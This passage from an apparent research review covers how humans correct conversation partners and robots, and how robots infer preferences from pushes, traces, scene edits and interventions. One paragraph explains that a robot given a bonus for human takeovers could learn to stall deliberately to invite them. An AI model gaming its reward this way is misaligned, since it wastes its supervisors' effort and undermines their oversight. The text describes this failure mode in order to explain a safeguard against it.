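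Even the people in a conversation can be unsure whether a repeat signals a problem. A landlady mentions that the living room is at the back, and the caller repeats this. The landlady starts to go on with her description, then stops to explain why the location matters. She seems to have heard the repeat first as an acknowledgement and then as a sign of puzzlement.

Kendrick's test relies on how the other person interpreted the question, which is a weakness if we want to know what the questioner meant. Kerry's "What" counts as a repair because James treated it as one. If an assistant used its own replies to judge which of its users' questions were repairs, it would confirm its own mistakes, so the user's next message is better evidence.

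### Correction in classrooms and at home

Correcting people is part of a teacher's job, and teachers usually know the answer before they ask the question. McHoul (1990), in *The organization of repair in classroom talk*, studied videos of geography lessons in Australian high schools to test the suggestion by Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks that adults correct children more freely than they correct each other.

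Teachers corrected students outright more readily than friends correct each other, but this was not their usual method. In McHoul's approximate count, someone other than the person who made the mistake, almost always the teacher, supplied the correction outright in 19 per cent of cases. In 55 per cent, someone else pointed out the problem and left the student to fix it. In the remaining 26 per cent, people corrected themselves without prompting. These were mostly teachers, who did most of the talking, and they were often only rephrasing. The preference for self-correction therefore holds in the classroom too, but with much more prompting than between friends.

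Much of that prompting consists of clues. A teacher asks where Mount Tom Price is, gets an answer he doesn't accept, and says "Have a look at the atlas". He then gives a page number and mentions a map of minerals. Eventually a different student correctly places it just above the Tropic of Capricorn in the north-west, so this is self-correction only if the whole class counts as one person. McHoul puts a question mark beside the "self" in this example and says he has reservations about treating clues as the start of a repair.

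Whether these corrections count as repair depends on what the trouble was. McHoul treats correction as one stage of repair, coming after the trouble occurs and someone points it out. Macbeth (2004), in *The Relevance of Repair for Classroom Correction*, argues that repair and classroom correction are different activities. In his view, people use repair to keep their talk intelligible, and a teacher can correct an answer only once the teacher and students understand each other.

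The atlas example supports Macbeth, because the teacher seemed to understand the first answer and wanted a better one. Another of McHoul's examples is less clear. A teacher asks about zones in the students' model towns, and a student starts describing the manufacturing industry. The teacher says, "No, residential we're interested in." The student says "Oh" and answers the new version of the question. McHoul lists this as a direct correction of the student, but it also looks like a third-position repair in which the teacher clarifies his own question.

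How broadly a learning system should apply a correction depends on whether the correction fixes a fact or clarifies a question. A teacher who corrects a fact about Mount Tom Price presumably wants the student to remember it for the exam, while a teacher who says he meant residential areas has only clarified one question.

Parents often correct children's language by embedding the right form in a reply. If a child says "he falled down", a parent may answer "yes, he fell down". Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult Reformulations of Child Errors as Negative Evidence*, examined recordings of five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults reformulated the children's mistakes more often than they repeated what the children had said correctly. They reformulated errors in pronunciation, word endings, vocabulary and sentence structure at similar rates.

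The children seemed to notice the corrections. Some repeated the corrected words in their next turn or acknowledged them with "yeah", and they sometimes rejected a reformulation when the adult had misunderstood them. This is good evidence that a young child can notice an embedded correction without anyone saying "no". But a child who says "fell" right after a parent does may still say "falled" the next morning. It would also be hard to tell how much of any later improvement came from the corrections, because the study had five children and did not control what else they heard.

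### How far the fix reaches

People sometimes use repair to settle how far an instruction reaches. In one of Schegloff's recordings, Belle is arranging to visit her friend Alice and tells her not to prepare anything. Alice says that she won't, and that it will be whatever it will be. Belle replies, "No! I don't mean that," and explains that she will be going out to lunch, so a cup of coffee would be fine, but Alice shouldn't bother with anything else. Belle's original instruction could have ruled out everything or only elaborate cooking, and she uses the repair to set a limit between the two.

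In a radio discussion of crime in the suburbs, a teenage caller says the kids involved don't usually "rob" to get the object. Well over a page of transcript later, the host mentions a kid who robs a store and escapes by car. The caller objects that he doesn't mean major crimes, only school vandalism such as broken windows. He can repair such an early remark because the host has just applied the same word too widely.

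Belle and the caller each set the limit only after a reply showed that the other person might have the wrong limit in mind. This is efficient because nobody has to list every exception in advance, but it depends on the listener revealing how they understood the instruction. If a user says "no, shorter" and the assistant writes a shorter summary, the user can check the summary. If the assistant also stores "prefers brevity" without telling them, they won't know to object until a later answer comes out too short, and by then they may not connect it with what they said about the contract.

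Recordings of conversation provide little evidence about such later occasions. Albert and de Ruiter describe a "good enough to carry on" standard, under which an exchange succeeds even if people later turn out to have understood it differently. Schegloff likewise describes repair as a way people deal with the immediate problem. The recordings show that the customer switched to "threads" and that Ben repeated "Butterfield". Someone would have had to record the customer's next visit to the shop, or what Ben called the diet a week later, to find out how far those corrections reached.

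## Experiments in which robots learn from being pushed

A researcher can easily see how a push affects a robot, because the robot's weights are numbers in a file and the rest of its movement shows whether the correction carried over. Losey and colleagues ran two studies in which people pushed a real seven-jointed arm while it carried a cup. Later experiments dealt with harder cases, such as pushes that make sense only when considered together and pushes about something the robot has no feature for.

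### An arm that learns and an arm that yields

In the first study, ten people worked with two versions of the arm. One version updated its weights after each push and planned a new path. The other used impedance control, so it gave way when pushed and then returned to its original path. The robot began each task by making a mistake. It tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table, or carried it over a laptop. The robot tracked only path length and the feature it was getting wrong, so it had only one weight to learn. Everyone tried each task twice with each version.

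People used less force on the learning arm and pushed it for less of the 15-second movement. Its path also came closer to the correct one, as measured by the feature that needed fixing. All three differences were statistically significant by a wide margin. People did slightly better on a second attempt with the yielding arm but not with the learning arm, perhaps because a yielding arm is easier to get used to.

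Participants also rated both versions on a seven-point scale, where higher scores are better.

| What participants rated | Yielding arm | Learning arm |
|---|---|---|
| It understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| It took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| It worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| I could easily anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Its response did not surprise me | 3.10 | 3.70 |

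The learning arm did much better on understanding, effort and collaboration, but people didn't find it more predictable. The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. One participant wrote that the robot "seemed to quickly figure out what I cared about". Another thought that if they pushed hard enough, "it would seem to fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly. The robot has no such mode, but a harder push bends the path further and so changes the weight more. Someone who believes in the mode could therefore easily teach the robot more than they intended.

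The yielding arm was a weak baseline because it keeps nothing from a push. A robot that kept the changed path for the rest of the movement would also have saved participants work, but Losey and colleagues compared their method with that kind of robot only in simulation. The user study therefore shows that keeping something from a push is better than keeping nothing, but not that learning a general preference is better than making a local fix.

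### One weight or all of them

The robot had only one weight to learn, so it never had to work out which feature a person meant to change. That problem did arise in Losey and colleagues' simulation of a person who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards their body. The one-at-a-time robot needed correction on 3.56 time steps, compared with 5.24 for the all-at-once robot. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two robots behaved the same way.

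The researchers gave the simulated person a kind of error that the one-at-a-time rule handles well. Their second study tested whether real people make similar mistakes. Twelve people used both rules on the real arm, which now tracked path length, the cup's height above the table and its tilt. In one task only the height weight started out wrong, and in the other both the height and tilt weights did.

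| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and tilt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and correct weights | No clear difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Tilt on the final planned path | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Height on the final planned path | All-at-once better | One-at-a-time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |
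| Force and time spent pushing | No clear difference | No clear difference |

When people had to fix only the cup's height, the one-at-a-time rule protected the tilt, which was already right, but oddly did worse on the height. This may be because a person pressing down on a cup often tips it as well. Whenever the tilt changes more than the height, the rule updates the tilt and throws away the information about height.

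Participants thought the one-at-a-time robot was better at updating what they meant to change, and that they had less to undo. But they didn't feel they had taught it more successfully, and the two rules led to similar movements overall during the task. Losey and colleagues expect most real tasks to need several corrections, which would favour updating one weight at a time. That seems reasonable, but their robot had only three features, all easy to understand. With 20 features, the one that changes most could often be the wrong one.

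### What the participants already knew

People differ in how high they like their cups carried, and researchers can't observe that preference directly. Losey and colleagues needed a known objective to score the robot against, so they chose one themselves. They showed participants the robot's original path and the path they should teach it, and asked them to correct the robot with as little pushing as possible. In the second study, they also explained which features the robot tracked and how each learning rule worked.

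These choices made the assumptions behind the update rules true.

| Assumption about the person | How the researchers made it true |
|---|---|
| They have a fixed objective | They assigned one for each task |
| The robot's features can express it | They built it from those features |
| They push because the robot's objective is wrong | They started the robot with a wrong objective |
| They would rather not push | They asked for as little pushing as possible |

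Participants had no reason to want the cup lowered just this once, so a push could not have been a correction meant only for that occasion. They were also unlikely to push because they had wrongly predicted the robot's motion, since they had already watched its original path. The design therefore made it correct to treat a push as evidence about the reward.

The experiments could still have failed, because pushing a seven-jointed arm is awkward and people's pushes might have been too messy for a simple rule to learn from. The results show that a robot can recover a preference from real pushes when the preference exists and the robot can represent it. They don't show how often someone who shoves a robot at home has such a preference. The robot also had to apply what it learned only to the same cup on the same table, so the studies provide little evidence about scope.

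Showing people the ideal path may have made their corrections more informative than usual, because they knew what to aim for. Someone reacting to a mistake may settle for the first acceptable correction. Wang and Fitzgerald allow for this by assuming only that a corrected path is better than the one it replaced.

Explaining the learning rules to participants could also have affected the results. Someone who knows that the robot learns one feature at a time can fix the height first and the tilt afterwards. Losey and colleagues never told people to do this, and they explained the rules so that participants would not have to work them out during the experiment. But the one-at-a-time rule might work less well with people who haven't had it explained. All but one of the 22 participants across the two studies had technical backgrounds, which probably made the explanation easier to use.

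Wang and colleagues told 120 people that a robot was learning from their corrections when it was actually following pre-planned motions. This design is a better way to study what people do when they believe they are teaching, but it can't show whether a robot would have learned the right thing.

### Reading several pushes together

Both of Losey and colleagues' rules treat each push as a separate piece of evidence. That causes trouble with the two-armed robot and the bag of groceries, where steering one arm to safety squeezes the bag until the person moves the other arm. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li and colleagues give each candidate set of weights θ a score for the whole sequence of K pushes:

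D(θ) = Σ αᴷ⁻ᵗ · R(ξₜ, θ) − γ Σ ‖aₜ‖²

Here aₜ is push number t, ξₜ is the path that results from it, and R is the reward for that path. The constant α reduces the influence of earlier pushes, and γ sets the penalty for effort. The formula includes the reward for every path, not only the last, because people are unlikely to let their groceries be crushed to avoid an extra push.

The robot then compares D(θ) with D*(θ), the best score that a person with those weights could have achieved in the same number of pushes:

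P(pushes | θ) ≈ exp(D(θ) − D*(θ))

Suppose someone pushes the first arm towards the correct basket, squeezing the bag, then pushes the second arm and restores the bag's shape. To keep the arithmetic simple, α is 1 and effort is left out. The scores are invented.

| | Cares about the bag | Doesn't care about the bag |
|---|---|---|
| Path after the first push | 2 | 4 |
| Path after the second push | 5 | 5 |
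| Total, D | 7 | 9 |
| Best possible total, D* | 7.5 | 12 |
| exp(D − D*) | 0.61 | 0.05 |

The paths are worth more to someone who doesn't care about the bag. But that person could have done much better by using the second push to get closer to the basket instead of using it on the bag. If the two possibilities started out equally likely, the robot now puts the probability that the person cares about the bag at 92 per cent. Finding the best possible totals is slow, so the robot calculates them before the task begins.

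Nine people tried this with two real arms, pushing one arm at a time, for five runs each. The researchers told them which basket to aim for and asked them not to squeeze or stretch the bag. The robot had to pick the correct reward function from three candidates, so guessing would have been right about 33 per cent of the time. The robot was right 82 per cent of the time when it considered the pushes as a sequence and 53 per cent when it compared only the final path with the original. When it treated the pushes as independent, it was right 31 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

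The final path falls short because people can't fix everything at once. Along it, the robot may keep the right distance from the hat on one stretch and hold the bag properly on another, without doing both throughout. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when 15 people steered simulated robots in a web browser. Looking only at the final path worked about as well as considering the sequence with one robot, but much worse with a team of two.

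Nine people is a small sample, and accuracy varied a lot between them. Picking from three candidates is also much easier than learning weights from scratch, because the right answer is always on the list. Still, the gap between 82 and 31 per cent is large.

### Pushes that no known feature explains

Considering pushes together doesn't help if the robot has no feature for what the person cares about. Bobu and colleagues deal with this by lowering β, the measure of how reliably the person chooses, when the known features explain a push badly. Working out β and the weights together takes too long while someone is holding the arm, so they use a shortcut based on how efficient the push was:

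β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

In this formula, u is the person's push and u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. k is the number of dimensions of a push, and λ is the weight on effort.

Suppose the robot has a feature for the cup's height but none for its tilt. Someone who presses the cup straight down puts nearly all their effort into changing its height. If they instead twist it upright, the cup also moves down a little, but a much gentler push could have lowered it by the same amount. With k = 7, λ = 1 and a push whose squared size is 10, β̂ is 3.5 if the gentlest push with the same effect on height has a squared size of 9, and only 0.39 if it has a squared size of 1. The robot then scales down its update according to the probability that one of its features explains the push.

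To find out which values of β̂ should count as low, Bobu and colleagues recorded 12 people pushing a robot arm that followed a fixed path and did not learn. Each person tried to correct one feature. The researchers then varied which features were included in the software and recalculated β̂ for the same pushes. The estimates were higher when the feature that the person was correcting was included. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature also noticeably changed the included ones, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things that people did not mean to teach it.

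Another 12 people then corrected a robot that either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. Each fault appeared in two versions of the task, one in which the robot had the relevant feature and one in which it did not. When the robot had the feature, discounting made no significant difference to its performance. When it lacked the feature, discounting brought its behaviour closer to the target and made its weights shift less. People also noticed less unintended learning. They didn't think the robot understood them any better, which makes sense because a robot that ignores a push learns nothing from it about what the person wants.

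The researchers set the objective and showed participants the desired path, as in Losey and colleagues' studies. The method also has two weaknesses that matter more outside the laboratory.

A robot that lacks the feature guiding a person's behavior can mistakenly explain that behavior with a feature it does have. When Bobu and colleagues applied the same idea to full demonstrations, they asked people to guide a cup while keeping it away from their own bodies. The robot had no feature for distance from the person. Some people's routes also happened to avoid a laptop, and from one such route the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.

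A low β̂ also doesn't show why the push was hard to explain. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. If someone with an awkward reach pushes inefficiently to correct a feature the robot already knows, the robot will largely ignore the push. Discounting also gives little protection against wrong forecasts, because a person who wrongly expects the arm to lower the cup too far may still lift it efficiently, and the robot will then learn from that push in full.

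The one-at-a-time rule and discounting both did less well in a later test. In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) had 12 people teach a real robot arm three tasks with each method. With these methods, some people spent a long time correcting the robot and still ended up with poor behaviour, while others gave up after a few pushes. The researchers' own method required less correction time and produced behaviour closer to the target. It adjusts the learning rule in advance by training on simulated people who push imperfectly, so that as many of their pushes as possible move the weights in the right direction.

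The method needs a list of preferences that people are likely to have, and the list in this study included the preferences participants would teach in two of the three tasks. When Mehta and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm a wrong list, their method did about as well as the other methods. Part of its advantage may therefore have come from a list that roughly matched what people would ask for.

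### Teaching the missing feature

A robot could ask about a push it can't explain instead of ignoring it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method in which the robot asks the person for feature traces. To teach the robot about the laptop, the person places the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this from different heights and in different directions.

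A trace is useful because the feature should decrease all the way along it. If φ(s) is the strength of the feature in state s, the robot assumes that the person orders any two states correctly with probability

P(s before s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

This is the Boltzmann formula again, applied to a feature instead of a reward. Every pair of states in a trace provides a comparison, so a trace with 39 states provides 741. The robot also assumes that all traces start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one. It trains a small neural network on these comparisons, adds the learned feature to its list, and then uses the original push to update the weights.

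The researchers first tested the method with traces from an expert who knew how it worked. With ten traces, a real robot arm learned good versions of most of the six features they tried, including distance from a laptop and keeping a cup upright. The hardest feature penalised passing between two objects. They then compared the method with learning a reward function from ten full demonstrations. Feature traces led to a more accurate reward function in all three tasks, even though the demonstrations contained more data.

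However, the robot had difficulty learning from positions and angles at once, because the two tended to change together in ways that had nothing to do with the feature. So the researchers trained each feature on only one of them. In a home, the robot would have to make that choice without knowing what the person was trying to teach.

Because of the pandemic, the user study took place in a simulator, where 12 people with technical backgrounds dragged an arm with a cursor. Each person gave ten traces for each of three features. The features learned from these traces were much closer in quality to the expert's than to an untrained network's. Reward functions built on them were also more accurate than ones learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm, although an expert provided the corrections used to combine the features.

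The participants knew what to teach because the researchers had told them. After a real correction, the person has to work out which aspect of the robot's behaviour bothered them. The method assumes that they can, which Bobu and colleagues say they still need to test. It may be hard to do. The radio caller who was afraid of bridges couldn't say what frightened her until the host suggested some answers. Bobu and colleagues also point out that people may not know how to give traces for abstract features such as comfort. Even so, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a 2022 extension of the method, relies more heavily on traces. People teach the robot every feature separately before they demonstrate the whole task.

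People could also name the missing feature in words. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a language model turns a typed correction into changes to the robot's list of features. Given "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model can add a feature for the laptop, broaden it to cover all electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature for a bowl. The robot then learns the features' weights from demonstrations. In simple grid worlds, this method scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59.

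Twelve people also typed corrections for a simulated arm and thought this method understood their intentions better than two alternatives did. But the researchers had again fixed the preferences in advance. For the coffee task the preference was to avoid electronics, so broadening "laptop" to "electronics" was bound to be right. A user who cared only about the laptop, perhaps because it was borrowed, would have typed the same sentence. The researchers acknowledge that the language model's common sense works for widely shared preferences and fails for unusual ones. Their method also ignores how much a feature matters, so "stay even further away from the laptop" has no more effect on the weights than "stay away from the laptop".

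### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Suppose a cup stands next to the laptop on the desk, and only the laptop matters. Whenever a person moves the robot's arm away from the laptop, they also move it away from the cup. More corrections of this kind may not help the robot learn which object matters, because both distances keep changing together.

In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) propose having the robot replay the same motion while the person moves objects in the scene until the motion is acceptable. If the person moves the laptop and leaves the cup where it is, the change can't be about the arm's posture or the length of its path. The paper's learning method, FERRET, extends feature traces to edits of the scene.

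They tested the cup and laptop problem with several models. When the traces moved the robot, none of the models learned that only the laptop mattered, and all of them marked the area around both objects as one to avoid. When the traces moved the laptop instead, one model, which Ngui and colleagues call the relational model, learned something close to the correct feature.

The relational model calculates where the robot's gripper is relative to each object, then scores each object separately. Moving the laptop ten centimetres to the left therefore has the same effect on the laptop's score as moving the gripper ten centimetres to the right. The model is also given each object's type, so it can link the feature to laptops. The original feature-trace model lacked this information and could not make that link. Two graph networks, which had to learn the relations between objects, marked too wide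 an area as one to avoid.

The graph networks did better when the laptop mattered only if the robot was carrying an open cup. While the robot carried an open cup, the researchers moved it away from the laptop. They then provided an equal number of traces with a closed cup and labelled them as showing no preference. The graph networks learned almost perfectly that the closed cup was safe. So the best model depended on the kind of preference, which a designer often won't know beforehand.

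Ngui and colleagues generated all the traces themselves. Their results show that scene edits can contain information that robot traces lack, and that a suitable model can use it. They don't show that other people would think of editing the scene, or that their edits would be useful. The researchers plan a user study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

Outside an experiment, a scene edit may be harder to interpret than a push. In Ngui and colleagues' setup, the person moves the laptop to teach the robot about it, but people at home often move a laptop just to get it out of the way. A robot that sees someone clear the desk has to decide whether the person was teaching it to avoid laptops or making room for the robot to continue as before.

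## Experiments on when people correct and when they let an error pass

In the pushing studies, researchers told people what to teach and then measured what the robot learned. Those studies can't show how often people correct a robot that was doing fine, or how often they watch it fail and do nothing. A learning system needs both rates to interpret corrections and silence. If people stepped in before every error and at no other time, a correction would always mean the robot was about to fail and silence would always mean it was doing fine, but real supervisors are less reliable than that.

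### A competent robot and a poor one

Wang and colleagues counted both kinds of mistake in their 2025 study of a robot arm sorting coloured shapes. Each of the 60 participants watched the arm make 64 attempts to put a shape in the hole of the same colour, and could take hold of it at any time. The researchers programmed the robot to succeed on 75 per cent of attempts for half the participants and on 25 per cent for the other half. Half of the planned failures ended at a hole of the wrong colour, and the rest missed the holes altogether. Because the researchers had planned every movement, they knew what would have happened without the correction, which people usually don't know when a correction is made at home or at work.

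The researchers also varied how the arm moved. Some people saw short, efficient movements. Others saw exaggerated movements that revealed the target hole early, or misleading ones that first headed for other holes.

In the published results, people corrected the competent robot sooner, missed fewer of its failures and gave it more unneeded corrections. The researchers had expected the opposite on all three measures because they thought people would trust the competent robot.

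| Measure | Prediction | Competent robot | Poor robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | More with the competent robot | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | More with the poor robot | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement still to come when people stepped in (efficient movements) | Less with the competent robot | 14.2% | 4.6% |
| The same, for movements that revealed the target | Less with the competent robot | 16.1% | 4.4% |

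Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, whereas with a poor robot they wait until it is clearly about to fail. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. The timing figures also combine needed and unneeded corrections. Unneeded corrections may tend to come early, because people have no reason to grab the arm once the shape is over the right hole.

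Movements that revealed the target didn't make people significantly better at predicting failures. With ten people for each combination of robot and movement, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. People missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second, so tiredness probably doesn't explain the misses.

The study also tested the assumption, common in models of pushing, that people trade effort against precision. Corrections that took more effort were slightly more precise in every group, but the rank correlation never rose above 0.18. The researchers see this as support for the assumption, but the support is weak. A robot that treated hard pushes as precise would often be wrong.

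### What a correction and a silence are worth

A robot doesn't know which of its attempts would have failed. It knows only which ones people corrected, so it has to reason backwards. Let f be the share of attempts that would fail, m the share of those failures that people let pass, and u the share of successes that people correct anyway. Then

P(would have succeeded | correction) = (1 − f)·u / [(1 − f)·u + f·(1 − m)]

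P(failure | no correction) = f·m / [f·m + (1 − f)·(1 − u)]

Based on the published averages, about 23 per cent of the competent robot's corrected attempts would have succeeded without correction, compared with under 1 per cent of the poor robot's. A correction was therefore more reliable evidence of a real failure when the robot was poor.

Much of that gap comes from how often the robots failed. If people had missed 7 per cent of failures and corrected 6 per cent of successes with both robots, the figures would still have been 16 and 2 per cent. As a robot improves, a growing share of the corrections it receives should therefore be unneeded, even if its supervisor's judgement stays the same. Unneeded corrections of the competent robot also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points and an average of 9.8, so a few people probably gave most of them. Perhaps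 because of this variation, the researchers found no significant difference between the robots in the share of each person's corrections that were unneeded.

Silence is harder to judge because the paper's figures conflict. The second formula implies that failures made up about 1 per cent of uncorrected attempts with the competent robot and 26 per cent with the poor one. The paper instead reports 7.1 and 4.1 per cent, and advises researchers to be more wary of silence when the robot is highly competent.

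The paper reports that people let 11.3 per cent of the poor robot's planned failures pass, and that failures made up 4.1 per cent of the attempts they left uncorrected. These figures can't both be right. Each person saw 48 planned failures, so at 11.3 per cent they let 5.4 pass on average. Nobody could leave more than 64 attempts uncorrected, so failures must make up at least 5.4/64 of the uncorrected attempts on average, or 8.5 per cent.

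The appendix lists how many corrections the researchers analysed for each robot, and these counts don't match the printed rates either. They match much better if the labels "competent" and "poor" are swapped for both the rate of missed corrections and the rate of failures among uncorrected attempts.

| | Competent robot | Poor robot |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections listed in the appendix | 539 | 1,411 |
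| Corrections implied by the printed rates | 608 | 1,287 |
| Corrections implied after swapping the labels | 567 | 1,409 |
| Failures among uncorrected attempts, calculated after the swap | 4.0% | 7.9% |
| Failures among uncorrected attempts, as printed but swapped | 4.1% | 7.1% |

Missing data couldn't explain the mismatch, because the appendix lists more corrections of the poor robot than the printed rates allow. Swapping the two robots' names also makes the appendix's repeat analyses, which leave out the first 4, 8, 16 or 32 attempts, roughly consistent. The paper doesn't mention a mix-up, and only the raw data could confirm one. Swapping the names of the two measures instead would fit nearly as well and lead to the same conclusion.

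If the labels are wrong, people missed 11.3 per cent of the competent robot's failures and only 2.8 per cent of the poor robot's, as the trust hypothesis predicted. They would then have been less accurate with the competent robot both when it failed and when it didn't, perhaps because its failures were rare enough to surprise them. The possible labelling error casts doubt on the claim that people withhold needed corrections from a poor robot. The other two reversals don't depend on these labels.

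The conclusion about silence is more secure. With either the printed rates or the swapped ones, an uncorrected attempt was more likely to be a failure with the poor robot than with the better one. This contradicts the paper's advice, but it makes sense because the poor robot had three times as many failures to overlook.

Even so, silence was very informative in this experiment. After the swap, the absence of a correction lowers the probability that an attempt failed from 25 per cent to 4 per cent with the competent robot, and from 75 per cent to 8 per cent with the poor one. But these people stood beside the arm with nothing else to do, and believed each success would earn them money. Someone cooking dinner would miss more failures, and people sometimes let errors pass in conversation even when they could have spotted them. If a supervisor missed half of the competent robot's failures and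 corrected 10 per cent of its successes, about 16 per cent of the uncorrected attempts would be failures.

Wang and colleagues argue that missed corrections do more harm than unneeded ones, because an unneeded correction still ends at the right hole, while an uncorrected failure can teach the robot that failure is acceptable. Their argument applies to a robot that learns from where the correction ends. A robot trained with RLIF, which penalises the step before each takeover, would learn to avoid a good movement if a person corrected it unnecessarily.

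### What people react to

In 2026, Wang and colleagues used 3,585 corrections from 120 people on the same task to study what leads up to a correction. They credit the data to the 2025 study, which describes only 60 people. The two datasets probably overlap, so we shouldn't count them as independent evidence.

The researchers described each movement by seven features, including how directly the arm was heading for the correct hole, how steadily it moved, and how short its whole path would be. A neural network then learned to predict, for each moment, whether the person would have stepped in by then. With all seven features, it predicted corrections better than a version given only path length, which stood in for the usual Boltzmann-rational model. The advantage was largest when the data included late corrections.

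No single feature accounted for most of the predictive accuracy. Direction seemed to matter most for corrections in the middle and later parts of the movement, and path length helped at most stages. Removing the distance to the hole usually improved the predictions, which suggests that people watched where the arm was heading more than how far it had left to go.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people respond to the whole movement so far, not just to its current state. Their main comparison doesn't test this, because both versions of the network received the whole sequence. It also provides little evidence about people's expectations. One feature measured how closely the arm followed the path a person might expect, but the researchers calculated that path with a controller instead of asking people what they expected.

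They also tested whether the timing of a correction helps a robot work out where the person wants the shape to go. Suppose there are two possible holes. The person's first pull on the arm slightly favours the right-hand one, with a probability of 60 per cent. But they grabbed the arm just as it passed the left-hand hole, and people who want the left-hand hole step in at that moment three times as often. The researchers combined the two clues like this:

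P(hole | time, pull) ∝ P(time | hole)^0.8 × P(pull | hole)^0.2

If the probability that the person steps in at that moment is 0.3 for the left-hand hole and 0.1 for the right-hand one, the left-hand hole becomes the more likely, at 69 per cent. The exponents set how much each clue counts. Wang and colleagues chose them by trying several values on corrections from the same dataset, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

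Combining timing with the first pull worked better than using either alone when the data left out corrections from the last tenth of the movement. With those corrections included, the first pull alone did better, because people who stepped in late usually grabbed the arm close to the right hole. By the time people let go, the arm's position almost completely identified the right hole, and timing added nothing. In a task this simple, timing helps only while the correction is under way. That could still be useful, since a robot that predicts the goal early can help the person finish.

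### Stalled progress and clumsy help

The eight people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study supervised a simulated robot while it was still learning. When they took over, the robot's latest action was usually about as good as its actions at other times, but its progress had stalled.

The researchers tested their progress-threshold rule on data they had held back.

| Basis for predicting a takeover | Predictions that were right | Takeovers it predicted |
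|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Quality of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Chance, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The robot's progress was the best predictor of when participants intervened, but more than four in five predictions based on it were wrong. According to the appendix, participants intervened when they judged the robot's behaviour "unsuccessful or making insufficient progress". If they had been told to do this, the result partly shows that they followed instructions.

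People's help was often poor. To measure it, the researchers estimated how many steps the robot would need to finish after the person's action and divided that by the number it would need after the best action. The best action scores 1, and worse actions score higher. People's full demonstrations averaged 1.91 and their corrections 3.16. If the best action would leave the robot 20 steps from finishing, an average demonstration would leave it about 38 steps away and an average correction about 63.

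Measured from start to finish, 83 per cent of takeovers made slower progress than the reference robot would have, and 30 per cent left the robot further from its goal. The person's action was better than the robot's own in only 52 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the participant. People steered the arm with a hand-held controller while watching a screen, so someone pushing a real arm by hand might do better. The scores also rely on estimates from a value function that the researchers trained.

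A robot that copied these corrections exactly would learn many bad behaviors. But the corrections were better than the robot's own choice more often than not, so ignoring them would waste information.

### Takeovers as hints

Teegavarapu and colleagues' learning method treats a takeover as a hint about where to look for a solution. The robot gets a small bonus for the actions people took, which makes it more likely to try similar ones. It also copies those actions slightly, but success at the task ultimately determines what it learns.

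It is difficult to stop a bonus for a takeover from also affecting the value of earlier steps, as RLIF's penalty does. With a bonus of 0.1 and a discount of 1 per cent per step, a position ten steps before a takeover would gain about 0.09. Getting stuck would become valuable because it brings a takeover, so the robot would learn to wait for one.

To prevent this, the robot keeps two estimates of value and trains them towards different targets:

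task target = r + γ · Q_task(next action)

hint target = r + b + γ · Q_task(next action)

Here r is the reward for completing the task, γ is the discount, and b is the bonus, which is zero unless a person was in control. The robot chooses its actions using the second estimate. Both targets use the first estimate for the value of the next action, and that estimate contains no bonus, so b counts only for the action the person took. In a small simulated maze, a learner with a single estimate overvalued the places it had visited and got stuck, while one with two estimates reached the goal.

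The bonus also fades on its own as the robot improves, because people take over less often and takeovers make up a shrinking share of the data it learns from.

When a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, this method succeeded in 50 per cent of 30 attempts. The strongest alternative, which copied takeovers but gave no bonus, never succeeded. On a pouring task the figures were 70 and 30 per cent, from only ten attempts each. The new method needed less help on both tasks. In simulations with a supervisor who never failed, however, methods that just imitated the corrections were competitive, so treating a correction as a hint helps mainly when the person is fallible.

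### How well the supervisor knows the robot

People also step in at different times depending on how well they know the robot. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some background in robotics or AI, and five had substantial experience. Everyone watched the same recordings and could intervene once in each tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much of the tunnel the robot covered.

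Novices stepped in earliest. The other two groups waited until the robot was nearer the point where the researchers had arranged for it to get stuck. The robot covered more ground after help from those two groups than after a novice's help or with no help. There was no significant difference between a novice's help and leaving the robot alone. In one tunnel, where the robot ran into little trouble until near the end, it did better alone than with human help.

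Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were helping the robot. On a ten-point scale, novices rated their confidence at 7.0, the experienced group at 6.8 and the middle group at only 4.2, although eight people didn't answer. Most participants said they would rather the robot asked for help, and novices were especially keen on this.

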